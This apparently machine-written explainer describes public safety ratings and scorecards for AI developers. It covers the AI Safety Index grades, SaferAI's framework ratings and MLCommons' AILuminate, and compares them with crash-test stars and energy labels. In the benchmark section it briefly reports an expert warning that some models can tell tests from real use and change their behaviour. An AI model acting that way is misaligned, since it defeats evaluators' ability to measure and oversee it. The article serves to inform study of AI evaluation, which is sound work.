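# Public Safety Ratings and Scorecards for AI Developers

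## What public safety ratings of AI developers are and why they exist

A public safety rating of an AI developer is a letter, percentage or label that an outside organisation uses to sum up how well the company manages the dangers of the AI it builds. Most of these ratings cover frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models are trained systems that can each do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, writing software or answering a medical question. The rater reads what the companies publish, adds what journalists and outside researchers have found, and condenses it all into a result that people can understand at a glance.

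The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute aims to publish the index twice a year. The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and grades nine companies on the American school scale, from F (a fail, 0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). No company did better than a C+, and three failed.

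| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
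| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute prints this same grid on the first page of a two-page summary, so it is roughly what a member of the public sees. The full report runs to 125 pages. Eighty-five of those are grading sheets, on which the institute's staff set out the evidence on each company under 37 indicators, making 333 entries for the nine companies. An indicator is one item that a rating scores, such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy. A domain is a group of indicators that gets its own grade, and the six right-hand columns of the table are domains. Another sixteen pages cover the institute's survey of the companies, with the answers of the five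 that replied. Seven outside experts used this material to grade the companies domain by domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

### What the companies put on record

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card) that describes the tests it ran and the risks it knows about. Much of the card typically covers dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone break into a computer network. These results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability, which the field calls elicitation, so a low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence of safety. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests, and they may give it extra tools.

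One answer in the institute's survey shows how quickly these judgments become very hard for someone new to the field. The institute asked whether companies, before releasing their current model, had trained it further on a dangerous task to see how good it could get. OpenAI replied that it had not done so for GPT-5.5. It argued that testing helpful-only variants was appropriate for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it keeps to itself, and said it had run the retraining test on gpt-oss, whose weights it has released. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, because outsiders cannot freely retrain a model they do not hold. But it depends on nobody stealing the weights, and the institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting them because they rarely disclose it.

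A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models. Typically the company names capability levels that would worry it and promises particular safeguards once a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other recurring features, including commitments to halt development if the safeguards are not ready, timetables for testing, and internal and external oversight. It adds that each policy is unique, which makes them hard to compare. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), most of whom are researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, report that twelve companies published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Five of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 index have one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

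The wording of these policies matters, and developers change it. One of the institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for replacing a commitment to pause development unilaterally with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Someone who read only the current version would not know that the earlier commitment was stronger.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to score models, so the result is already a number. The index takes results from four sources, including two benchmarks from Stanford University. Reviewers for the index described passing these tests as "basic functionality", and the institute advises readers to treat the results as a floor. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* includes a warning from Yoshua Bengio's international panel of experts that some models can also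 tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

External testing means that people outside the company examine the model, ideally before its release. To judge such testing, a reader needs to know who paid the testers, how much access they had, and whether they were free to publish. The institute's reviewers found that payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limit the testers' independence. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside tests relate to its own internal use of a model. It said the testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. This disclosure exposed OpenAI to a specific criticism that the other companies did not face, because they gave no explanation.

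### Why anyone compresses this into a grade

Ratings reduce long safety assessments to grades and ranks that fit into a news story, which has no room for an argument about elicitation. Few people will read the Summer 2026 edition's 125 pages about nine companies, let alone the underlying documents. Press coverage of that edition gives a fair idea of how much reaches the public. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* led with the weakened pledges, then gave the top three companies' grades, the changes of rank at Meta and xAI, and the three fails. An AFP story, Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), described the index as a "semiannual safety ranking" and opened with Anthropic in first place.

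Condensing disclosures into ratings also makes companies easier to compare. Each developer chooses what to disclose and in what form, so two system cards can be equally long and have little in common. A rater can compare companies by applying the same 37 indicators to all of them. The institute also carried 35 of the 37 indicators over from its previous edition so that readers could follow each company's progress.

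Ratings are also meant to put pressure on companies, an aim the Future of Life Institute states openly. Competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety, and the institute wants to counterbalance that by making their practices "visible and comparable, creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It also wants to help policymakers and the public tell genuine safety measures from empty commitments. The theory is that a company can more easily ignore a vague complaint about its safety culture than a published F, which customers, recruits and legislators can all understand.

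When SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, released its first ratings, its founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that they were meant to develop a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). Campos presented the ratings as a stopgap until governments carry out their own assessments. He hoped they would push companies to improve their internal processes and to borrow from nuclear power, biosafety and aviation, where risk management is much older. Bengio, who endorsed the project, argued for an outside rater, saying, "We can't let them grade their own homework."

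Campos was speaking just after California's governor vetoed a bill to regulate the industry. The law has changed since then, and the institute now maps its indicators to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to state laws in California, New York and Illinois, some of them not yet in force. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly builds companies' safety frameworks into reporting requirements. This probably strengthens the case for ratings in the short run, because companies will produce more documents and someone still has to judge whether they are any good.

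Informing people and pressuring companies do not always call for the same rating. To inform people, the grades have to track how safe a company really is, and readers should be able to act on the differences between them. A rating meant to pressure companies can succeed as long as they care about the grade, even if it tracks safety only loosely. The institute wants to do both. It is also an advocate, and Axios noted that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Its advocacy does not make the grades wrong, but it is a reason to ask how the institute reached them.

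There is little evidence so far that the pressure works. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies and pointed out that more than half of them now answer it, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so. Five companies answered in both the winter 2025 and 2026 editions. In 2026, xAI failed to submit a response for the first time since the first edition.

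Readers of a grade still have to trust the companies, because the institute relies mainly on public information, cannot independently verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. They benefit from a panel that knows which omissions matter, but they also have to trust the panel's judgement.

### The editions so far

Stanford researchers published a related scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, but it scores how much developers disclose, not how safely they behave. SaferAI released its first ratings on 2 October 2024, scoring six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Chow reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate", that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and that Meta and Mistral were rated "very weak". xAI got 0 because, according to Campos, it had published barely anything about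 risk management.

The Future of Life Institute dates its first index to November 2024. That edition covered six companies in six domains, and each later edition has added one company. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) announced the second edition, with seven companies, on 17 July 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the third, with eight, on 2 December 2025. Mistral became the ninth company in July 2026.

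Comparing scores between editions requires some care, because the 2026 edition has two new indicators, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on military use of AI, and a new panel member. Anthropic's score barely changed, from 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.66. DeepSeek's fell from 1.02 to 0.47, and some of that drop may come from changes in the index rather than in DeepSeek's conduct.

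SaferAI switched from points out of five to percentages. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own safety-frameworks domain, but its own panel assigns the scores.

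On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the newest rating, an index that scores models rather than companies on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under common tricks for getting around them. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, wants to help users and decision-makers choose between models, so the index is aimed more at buyers than at regulators. On 2 December, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed Summer 2026 as the current edition of its own index.

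### The steps in making a rating

The institute describes its method in four steps: selecting indicators, selecting companies, collecting evidence and grading. These steps cover the work up to publication, but whether people should rely on a rating also depends on what happens afterwards. Including that later work, there are eight steps.

1. Choose the object. The Future of Life Institute rates companies, SaferAI looks at the risk management that companies set out in their frameworks, and Artificial Analysis rates models, which is closer to what crash-test stars and energy labels do.
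2. Gather the evidence, from public documents, surveys or the rater's own tests, and decide how to treat a company that publishes nothing.
3. Score the evidence and combine the scores, usually into a composite score, a single number made from several others.
4. Set the grades, by fixing the cut-offs at which one grade ends and the next begins.
5. Present the result, and find out what readers take it to mean.
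6. Watch how the rated companies respond. Some will improve. Others may game the rating, which means raising the grade without a matching gain in the safety that it stands for.
7. Test the grades against outcomes. The technical term is predictive validity, the degree to which better grades go with less harm afterwards.
8. Govern the rating: settle who runs it, who pays for it and what follows from a bad grade.

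## Choosing what to rate: a company, a document or a product

A rater must first decide what the grade will describe. A grade on a car or a refrigerator describes something a person can buy. AI ratings often resemble these grades but describe a different kind of thing. Crash-test stars and energy labels are a useful starting point because their makers have worked out every step between the product and its rating.

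### How a star and an energy class come about

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) awards stars to a particular make, model, body type and model year. It buys the car new and, for the frontal test, crashes it head-on into a rigid wall at 35 miles per hour (56 km/h), with a dummy the size of an average man belted into the driver's seat and one the size of a small woman beside it. Sensors in each dummy record how sharply the head decelerates, the load on the neck, how far the chest compresses and the force along the thigh bones.

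NHTSA converts each reading into a probability by means of an injury curve, a formula that researchers fitted to laboratory data on how much the human body can take. The curve gives the chance that a real person would suffer an injury of a set severity at that reading. The agency then combines the four chances into one:

chance of injury = 1 − (1 − head) × (1 − neck) × (1 − chest) × (1 − thigh)

Suppose the driver's chance of injury is 2% for the head, 6% for the neck, 3% for the chest and 1% for the thighs. The chance of escaping all four injuries is 0.98 × 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 88.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 11.5%. A chance below about 10% earns five stars, 10 to 15% four, 15 to 20% three, 20 to 40% two, and 40% or more one, so this driver's seat gets four. NHTSA repeats the calculation for the passenger and averages the two. A separate overall rating also includes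 side impacts and rollover risk.

The frontal star rating therefore estimates only how likely a belted person in the front of the car is to be badly hurt in this crash. NHTSA tells buyers to compare frontal stars only between vehicles of similar weight, because hitting a fixed wall resembles hitting a vehicle of the same weight. A small car and a large pickup can both have five stars, but the people in the small car will still fare worse if the two collide.

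The European Union's energy label for refrigerators depends on a single measured quantity, electricity. The tester runs the appliance in a room at 16°C and again at 32°C, then uses the average to calculate annual consumption. The energy efficiency index is that consumption as a percentage of the standard EU rules set for an appliance of the same volume and layout. An index of up to 41 earns an A, up to 51 a B, up to 64 a C, up to 80 a D, up to 100 an E, up to 125 an F, and anything higher a G.

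A refrigerator that uses 150 kWh a year against a standard of 250 has an index of 60 and gets a C. A larger one that uses 210 kWh against a standard of 350 has the same index and grade, although it adds 40% more to the electricity bill. The letter compares a refrigerator with others of its kind. For a household concerned about the bill, the annual consumption, also on the label, is more useful.

### Rating a model's answers

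The AI rating closest to this pattern is AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons. MLCommons founder Peter Mattson argued that AI models need industry-standard testing just as cars and planes do, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*.

The benchmark described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) uses a written standard that defines twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified financial or medical advice, and sets out what makes an answer a violation. Testers prompt the system in ways designed to draw out such answers, for example by asking plainly for bomb-making instructions. A group of language models trained for the job then marks each answer as violating or not, and people check a small share of the marks. For each language, MLCommons has 12,000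 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 that it keeps private for the official test.

The percentage of violating answers determines the grade, mostly by comparison with a reference. To make the reference, MLCommons combines the results of the two best-performing small open-weight models. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download, and "small" here means fewer than 15 billion parameters. The right-hand column below shows the scale defined in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* for an imaginary reference that gives violating answers 2% of the time.

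| Grade | Violating answers | With a reference at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of all answers, whatever the reference | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference | Below 1% |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times as many | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | Above 3%, up to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Above 6% |

Only the top grade has an absolute threshold. A system that violates the standard in 1.8% of its answers gets a Good against the current reference. If better small models appear and MLCommons resets the reference to 1%, the same system giving the same answers gets a Fair. NHTSA and the EU can also tighten their scales, but their cut-offs do not automatically follow the products on the market. MLCommons' approach keeps grades meaningful as models improve, but a Good in one version of the benchmark may not match a Good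 in the next.

MLCommons grades a specific configuration, which can include filters around the model. Its English results list the model Mistral Large once on its own and once with output moderation, a filter that screens the answers. Grades can also differ by language. Google's Gemma 2 9b earned a Very Good in English and a Good in French. MLCommons therefore requires companies that quote a grade to name the system, the language, the benchmark version and the date they looked up the result.

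AILuminate suits someone choosing a chatbot, or a developer looking for weak spots, because it grades the product itself, regardless of the company's reputation. But its prompts are artificial, each test covers a single question and answer, and the imagined user has at most moderate knowledge. On its French page, MLCommons says the tests have only "negative predictive power". A bad result reveals a weakness, while a good one means that the testers found no critical weakness.

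*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the makers of version 0.5 of the MLCommons safety benchmark found problems that could have led people to think a system was safer than it was, and that more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for version 1.0. MLCommons has since drafted a separate test of how much less safe a system becomes when users try to get around its refusals.

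### Rating what a company promises

SaferAI rates companies' documents. In 2024 it considered everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers, but it later narrowed its scope to safety frameworks alone. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework is a formal, continuing commitment, while a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped. Companies also differ greatly in how much they publish, so rating everything could favour the larger ones. System cards vary so much in detail, even between models from one company, that they are hard to score consistently.

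A rating of this kind shows what a company has committed to, and how firmly. Those commitments have some legal weight, since under California's SB 53 a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. However, Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. Rating only the text also lets other people read the same pages and check the score.

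A rater who scores documents also has to choose which document to score. By the end of 2025 Anthropic had published two relevant ones, a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of the policy because they found it more comprehensive than the framework. Anthropic replaced that version with a third in February 2026, so the 34% that put the company at the top of their table applies to a version no longer in force.

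The larger weakness is that companies do not always do what they write. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a system card. Stelling and colleagues add that an early draft of the framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of hacking ability, and that xAI left the thresholds out of the final version. A rater who reads only the final text can see that the thresholds are missing, but not that Grok 4 would have crossed them. The method also credits a company for having a process without testing whether it works, so a company could score well for a threshold set too high to catch anything.

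### Rating what a company does

The remaining raters assess companies' conduct. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on their frameworks and many other practices for preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated it and its companion site, AI Safety Claims, in September 2025. AI Lab Watch's scores are now more than a year old. The institute still uses its record of companies' published safety research, and institute staff add newer work and work by companies that Stein-Perlman did not cover.

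Stelling and colleagues compared their results with AI Lab Watch's, and the difference shows how much the choice of what to rate matters. They scored Meta above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also put Google DeepMind ahead, and SaferAI gave it 20% and Meta 21%. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta's high score to its framework, which contains more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Broader ratings also count things such as research output and system cards. Both rankings could be right, but a journalist who used either to call one company safer would be going beyond what the raters measured.

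The Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators cover both company conduct and product performance. *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), the institute's evidence sheet for one indicator in the previous edition, lists the model used to represent each company. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.90, Alibaba's Qwen3 0.79, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.74 and Grok-4 0.40. Qwen3 scored higher than Gemini, but Alibaba Cloud received a D- overall in that edition and Google DeepMind a C, because the benchmark was one of 35 indicators and many of the others concerned matters such as governance and whistleblowing. A buyer who relied on the company grades to decide which of those two models was better at refusing would have chosen the one that scored lower on this test.

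The case for rating companies anyway is that the most worrying model may be one that nobody outside has seen. Developers use models internally before release, and a product test cannot cover a model that does not yet exist. A company rating can also assess whether the company would stop a dangerous training run and whether an employee could safely raise the alarm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly describes the index as more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products.

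In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also assessed developers' risk management. According to eWeek, they compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with high-priority practices for general-purpose AI, found that the companies followed them to varying degrees, and called for better documentation and controls in areas including risk assessment and the management of models after release. eWeek does not name the source of the practices, but it was probably *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), published through Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Unlike a single letter grade, this kind of assessment shows a risk manager which recommended practices a company is missing and therefore what it should do next.

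### How far the crash-test comparison holds

Crash-test star ratings work because the test is repeatable, the product is stable, experts agree on how to measure injury, and everyone knows what people use cars for. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

Repeatability is the easiest goal to get close to. AILuminate uses the same prompts, the same written standard and the same automatic markers for every system. MLCommons still warns of substantial uncertainty, because the prompts are only a sample, the markers make mistakes, and a system can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. More prompts would reduce the sampling error and more runs would average out the variation in answers, but neither would correct a marker that consistently misjudges some kind of answer. Company ratings are less repeatable. The Future of Life Institute lets each expert on its panel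 decide how much weight to give the indicators in a domain, so a different panel could reach different grades from the same evidence.

Change over time is a harder problem. Cars built in March and October are mechanically much the same, but developers replace and adjust their models all the time. MLCommons deals with this by naming dated versions, such as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 22 October 2024. The grade stays accurate, but fewer and fewer people use the version it describes. Downloaded open-weight models have an advantage over those that companies run on their own servers because they do not change by themselves. Anyone can retrain them, however, so a customer may be using a different version from the one tested. Company ratings also go out of date. The Summer 2026 index covers evidence up to 3 June, and eWeek points out that later policy changes did not affect the grades.

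AI ratings fall furthest short in measuring injury. AILuminate counts violating answers, and its overall percentage gives investment tips without a disclaimer the same weight as instructions for a weapon, though its separate grades for each hazard help distinguish them. No injury curve converts a 1.8% rate of violating answers into a number of people hurt. The shortfall is larger for catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for the risks it had modelled, and that all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. NHTSA could build its scale around a 15% chance of injury because it had decades of crashes and laboratory work to calibrate against, but a similar record for AI catastrophes could exist only after such catastrophes had happened.

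Cars also have a known use. People drive them on roads, where head-on collisions are a common cause of injury. But a general-purpose model may help a pupil with homework and write software for a bank. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that benchmarks miss harms such as AI-associated psychosis and the loss of independent thinking, and it added its indicator on military use partly to cover a setting unlike any chatbot test. Single-question tests also cannot detect harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

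A rater with a narrow question, such as how often a chatbot helps with a blunt request for something dangerous, can borrow much from NHTSA's car safety ratings and probably should. A rating of whether a developer would handle a dangerous model responsibly is more like a restaurant hygiene grade, which is based on inspecting the kitchen rather than testing every dish. However, hygiene inspectors can enter the kitchen, while raters of AI companies mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose.

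### Which companies to include, and whether one yardstick fits

An AI rater first has to decide which companies to include, whereas NHTSA can choose any car on sale. The Future of Life Institute includes companies that have deployed the most capable models, and those that did so in the past and are still investing in new ones. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. For the Summer 2026 edition, it judged capability by the 11 April 2026 standings on Arena, a website where users compare models' answers and vote for the better one.

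These rules can conflict. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it in for one more edition because of its sustained investment in highly advanced AI. DeepSeek then released its V4 model after the selection had closed. Mistral is the only European company in the index, so the regional rule would have been enough to include it regardless of its leaderboard rank. That makes sense for an index meant to compare regions, but it means the nine companies are not simply the nine most capable developers, and ninth place in the index does not mean ninth in the world.

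SaferAI rates frameworks, so Stelling and colleagues cover only the twelve companies that kept their promise, made at the Seoul summit, to publish one. These include Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and several smaller firms that the Future of Life Institute leaves out. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) are excluded because they made the promise but had not published a framework, and Alibaba and DeepSeek because they never made it. AILuminate covers systems of public interest, but developers can withdraw. According to its French results page, xAI's Grok-3, Tencent's Hunyuan and an NVIDIA model met the criteria but were left out because the provider had prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be omitted. Raters who work from public documents do not need permission, so the Future of Life Institute could give xAI an F even though the company ignored its survey.

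Mistral, which came last in the index, objected to the criteria. It told the news agency AFP, in Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, that the institute had designed them for closed models and that they penalise open-weight ones. The company argued that businesses that download its models decide how to tune and deploy them, and can build the safety controls their own setting requires. It added that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Max Tegmark replied that the institute's staff had contacted Mistral many times and that it had not even answered the questionnaire.

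Mistral has a point about some indicators. One covers protection against customers using further training to remove a model's safeguards, which a developer can hardly provide once the weights are on someone else's computer. AILuminate's results also give the argument some support. Mistral Large with output moderation earned a Very Good in its French test, so a Mistral model with the right controls can do well on a test of harmful answers. A company grade doesn't distinguish between the bare model and the same model with controls added by a careful customer.

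But this explains only a small part of an F. Openness does not stop a company from publishing a safety framework, protecting whistleblowers or letting outsiders test a model before release. Testing before release arguably matters more for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall them. AFP also pointed out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish many open-weight models, and all three scored higher than Mistral, though not by much. Mistral's openness is also limited. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, from the university centre behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, gives the company a zero for disclosing how it acquires training data and cites its statement that its training datasets and methods are proprietary. That information would help customers who are supposed to build their own controls.

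The Chinese companies raise a different problem, because the index gives much weight to voluntary policies and public documents, a more American and European practice. The Future of Life Institute therefore gives its reviewers a section on how China regulates AI, covering binding national laws, local rules, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. It also describes the relevant rules again in each domain. The section is meant to let reviewers judge a Chinese company within the system it works under, but it does not specify how much credit to give.

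The institute's recommendations suggest that reviewers gave companies some credit for Chinese regulation. The institute says the ratings of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect that regulation, not the companies' own leadership on safety, and asks all three to publish a full framework. For highly advanced systems, it calls leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity".

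How much credit a company should get for following binding rules depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone asking how likely a company's model is to cause harm should count a binding rule in full, perhaps more than a voluntary promise, because a company cannot drop a legal requirement when its competitors pull ahead. Someone asking how the company would behave where no law applies should give the rule less weight. The institute lets each reviewer decide and keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese company's D- reflects the likelihood of harm or how the company would behave without legal requirements.

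## Gathering evidence the rater can trust

Raters of AI companies depend heavily on what the companies disclose, though they can also use press reports, tests of public products and surveys. It therefore matters whether anyone outside the company has checked each claim behind a grade.

### Where the Future of Life Institute gets its evidence

Staff at the Future of Life Institute start with public documents, reading system cards, research papers, policies and blog posts. They also use recordings or transcripts of company leaders' interviews and government testimony. They prefer a company's own document to a news story about it, and they aim to use the same search procedure for every company.

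News reports cover what companies leave out, but some of this evidence is unproven. The institute's file on Anthropic includes press reports that its Claude model may have helped target a strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Reviewers cited the reported link when they criticised the company's military work, although Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied it and the US military was still investigating.

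Press coverage is also uneven, because journalists look harder at some companies than at others. The institute found no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers concluded there was little to evaluate, while others noted the absence of incidents. But incidents can go unreported if nobody looks for them.

To fill gaps in the public record, the institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April 2026. Nearly half the questions concern whistleblowing, and the rest cover outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, so reviewers would have known less about the other companies without the survey. Taking part is also one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain.

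Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's questions. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had usually answered before. xAI's overall score fell from 1.17 in December 2025 to 0.65. Its failure to answer may explain part of the fall, but reviewers also condemned the company over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children. The published grades do not separate the two effects.

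A survey answer is only the company's own claim, but a detailed one can help a rater judge how far to trust other evidence. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers need its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests. OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards report about those tests, and Google DeepMind has the same control over its model cards. Much of the evidence that looks independent therefore reaches the rater through the company being rated.

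### What neither rater can check

SaferAI dealt with uneven evidence by discarding most of it and scoring only safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues illustrate the trouble with other documents using open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model freely to find problems nobody has listed. Anthropic described this practice in 2022, but if its current framework does not mention it, a rater cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it.

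The narrower method makes clear what evidence each point rests on, but it underrates companies that do more than they write down and overrates those that do less, such as xAI, which broke its promise to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. They treat a low score only as a sign that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

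The Future of Life Institute draws on more kinds of evidence, but it too takes official reports on trust. Sometimes it also has to assume that companies obey the law. Its staff recorded DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as watermarking AI-generated text and images because a Chinese national standard requires companies to label such content. They noted that the government enforces the standard, but cited no test of whether the companies' products comply.

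The institute's ratings omit some important practices, such as the protection of model weights. The institute looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, but a company could measure its model's hacking ability carefully and still protect the weights poorly.

### Why silence and bad practice score alike

Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing its model. Staff found no public mention of outside testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. All four received an F for risk assessment, although only Z.ai had confirmed that it did no such testing. The grading scale defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", so reviewers have no separate mark for a company that may have done such testing without disclosing it.

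SaferAI also scores a framework 0% on any criterion it does not mention, whether the company neglects the practice or just hasn't written it down.

There is a good argument for lowering a company's score when it doesn't disclose information. If silence earned a neutral mark, any company with bad news would say nothing. A company with good test results also has an obvious reason to publish them, so silence is some evidence of a problem.

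That inference is weaker when disclosure is risky. Details of how a company guards its weights could help a thief, and a precise promise creates legal risk where the law can penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but argue that frameworks are meant to provide this kind of accountability. Their argument is more convincing for promises about testing than for security details.

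Raters also treat missing information differently from one indicator to the next. If a company publishes nothing about whether customers can retrain its best model or download its weights, the Future of Life Institute assumes the safer case, that they cannot. In one set of safety tests, where lower scores are better, Alibaba's model has no result for the test of whether attackers can manipulate an AI agent, so its average of 56.3 covers five tests instead of six. Z.ai scored 75.8 on that test, which was better than xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral. If Alibaba's model had scored the same, its average would have worsened to 59.6.

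One remedy is to report next to each grade how many indicators had any supporting evidence. Readers could then tell whether an F reflects known bad practice or a lack of evidence.

### What happens when nobody checks the claims

Older ratings show what can go wrong when the rater takes the applicant's word. Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports a covert test of the label by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Between June 2009 and March 2010, investigators invented four manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist.

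All four companies became Energy Star partners within two weeks, and 15 of the products received the label. One was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials told GAO that an automated system had probably approved it without anyone reading the description, because the efficiency figures were plausible. Another was a room air cleaner, shown on the company's website as a feather duster stuck to a space heater. When staff questioned a dehumidifier that claimed to be 20% more efficient than any other on their list, they accepted an email from the invented company confirming the figure.

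GAO's results look very different once the products that needed an independent check are separated from the rest:

| | Submitted | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check required | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Manufacturer's word enough | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

The two rejected products were a light bulb and a ventilating fan. Officials rejected the fan after contacting the testing body and learning that it had never tested it. The air cleaner needed proof that it met a safety standard, but nobody checked with the laboratory. Four products are too few to measure how well independent checks work, but they show that requiring a check achieves little unless someone follows up.

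GAO's test showed that false claims could get through, but not how many real manufacturers made them. It did not cover the programme's checks on products already on sale, which included tests by competitors and had caught some problems. In January 2010, for example, the appliance maker Haier settled with the government over four freezer models that may have used more electricity than it had reported. AI companies can test each other's public models in much the same way, but they can't test a rival's whistleblowing policy or internal safeguards.

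Wendt reports in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that the programme began to revamp its standards and certification after the investigation. Even before GAO published its findings, officials had planned to have independent laboratories test most kinds of product before certification.

US nursing homes offer evidence on what organisations report when a grade depends on it. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, gives each home one to five stars based on inspections and data about staffing and residents' health. Homes used to report their own staffing levels, but in 2018 Medicare switched to payroll records. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%. Some of that decrease may be because the old figures covered only two weeks and the new ones a whole quarter.

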